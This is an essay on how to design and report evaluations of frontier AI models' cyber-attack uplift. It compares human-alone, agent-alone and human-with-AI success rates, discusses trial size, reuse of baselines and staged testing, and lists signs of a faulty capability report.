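The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base threshold decisions on cumulative evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, but it accepts that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. The UK's AISI similarly warns about its estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that removing the token limit would push success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate those estimates reliably.

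The Forum suggests testing whether a model does much better than other available resources at five tasks that hold attackers back: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining greater privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target. It says a model might "assist with" three of these or do them "autonomously". Evaluators should separate assistance from autonomous success for each of the three, since assistance is evidence about T and autonomous success is evidence about A.

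Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The first result is the most relevant to a capability rating, and the later ones help show whether the safeguards work. Evaluators can also use one kind of evidence to explain another. If an agent keeps failing a cyber range, an expert who reads its logs may trace the failures to one missing step, and evaluators can then ask people to supply that step in a human trial.

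Aguirre and colleagues want policymakers and regulators to require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. The case for this is good because developers publish little about their trials. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. A developer could still report usefully by publishing the counts and conditions and giving only regulators the details that might help an attacker.

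A rule that mentions only "uplift" would leave out A, and a developer could satisfy it with a ratio or a comparison with its previous model. Regulators should ask for H, A and T separately. If a developer hasn't measured one of them, it should explain why and give any limits that the other two place on the missing value.

### The cost and delay of human trials

The main objection to this form is that human trials can't keep pace with new models. By the time RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, publicly available agents could solve all of the challenges. Paskov and colleagues found that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years, and one expert pointed out that repeating it on a newer model would require recruiting new participants.

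The objection holds for T, which can go out of date with every release, but it is much weaker for H, because people without AI don't become better hackers when a company releases a new model. RAND's follow-up was informative because researchers already knew how people had done on the same challenges.

#### Small repeated trials

Small trials are quicker, but they can detect only very large effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift.

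Suppose a cyber trial has ten people in each group and nobody succeeds without AI. An exact test won't find the difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level unless at least five of the ten people with AI succeed. A trial of this size could confirm that a model is very helpful to attackers, but it couldn't show that the model's uplift is below a 20-point threshold.

Repeating the trial five times would give 50 people in each group. But if the model changed between trials, the combined T would not describe any single version. The H results would be easier to combine, as long as the tasks and the kind of participant stayed the same.

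#### Reusing the human-alone group

Reusing H from an earlier trial roughly halves recruitment. But evaluators then no longer assign people to the two groups at random, so the new participants may be more skilled or more motivated than the old ones. AI in ordinary software can also make an old H out of date. Evaluators can check for both problems by adding a few unaided people to each new trial and comparing their results with the stored ones. They also need to keep the tasks private between trials.

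Hacking contests offer a ready-made human comparison group, but not always a suitable one. Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF 2025, a contest aimed at high-school students, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams. This put it in the top 3% of all teams, but only the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge. Rank also depends on who entered, so an evaluator would need the human success rate on each challenge and some assurance that the teams had worked without AI.

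#### Agents first, people where A is low

The most practical approach is to test the agent alone first and recruit people only if the lower bound on misuse uplift, A minus H, is below the threshold. Even many repeated agent runs would cost far less than a human trial.

If A is low, evaluators should run a human trial on the tasks where the agent fails. They can look at where it gets stuck and recruit people who might supply the missing step. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Before recruiting participants, evaluators can also have agents try the tasks, as one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested, to expose faults in the design.

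A developer under pressure to release may treat a low A as clearance and never run the second stage. Until it has the human results, the developer should treat the misuse question as open and keep stricter controls on users.

Another expert proposed using phased product releases as natural experiments, comparing people who already have a model with people still waiting for it. This could work well for office software, but it is a poor way to measure dangerous hacking ability, because the developer would learn how much the model helps attackers only after giving some of them access.

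Screening with agents and reusing H make the form practical for most releases. New human trials are still necessary, especially for models that advise people well but act poorly alone.

### Signs of a faulty report

A reader should be suspicious of a cyber report with any of these features:

- An uplift figure without H beside it, or one that compares the model only with its predecessor.
- Figures for H, A and T from different tasks, starting positions or model versions, with no warning that they aren't comparable.
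- One success rate for novices and trained users together.
- "No significant uplift" without an interval or the number of participants.
- A claim of autonomous success without the number of runs or a record of human interventions.
- A low score from a model with its safeguards on, presented as evidence that the model lacks the ability.
- A baseline with no date, or one that the developer chose after seeing the results.
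- A low A as the only reason for dismissing misuse risk.
- A single verdict of "safe" that doesn't identify the threshold or the attackers it covers.
- A finding of autonomous operation followed only by stricter refusals for customers, with no change to the company's internal controls.
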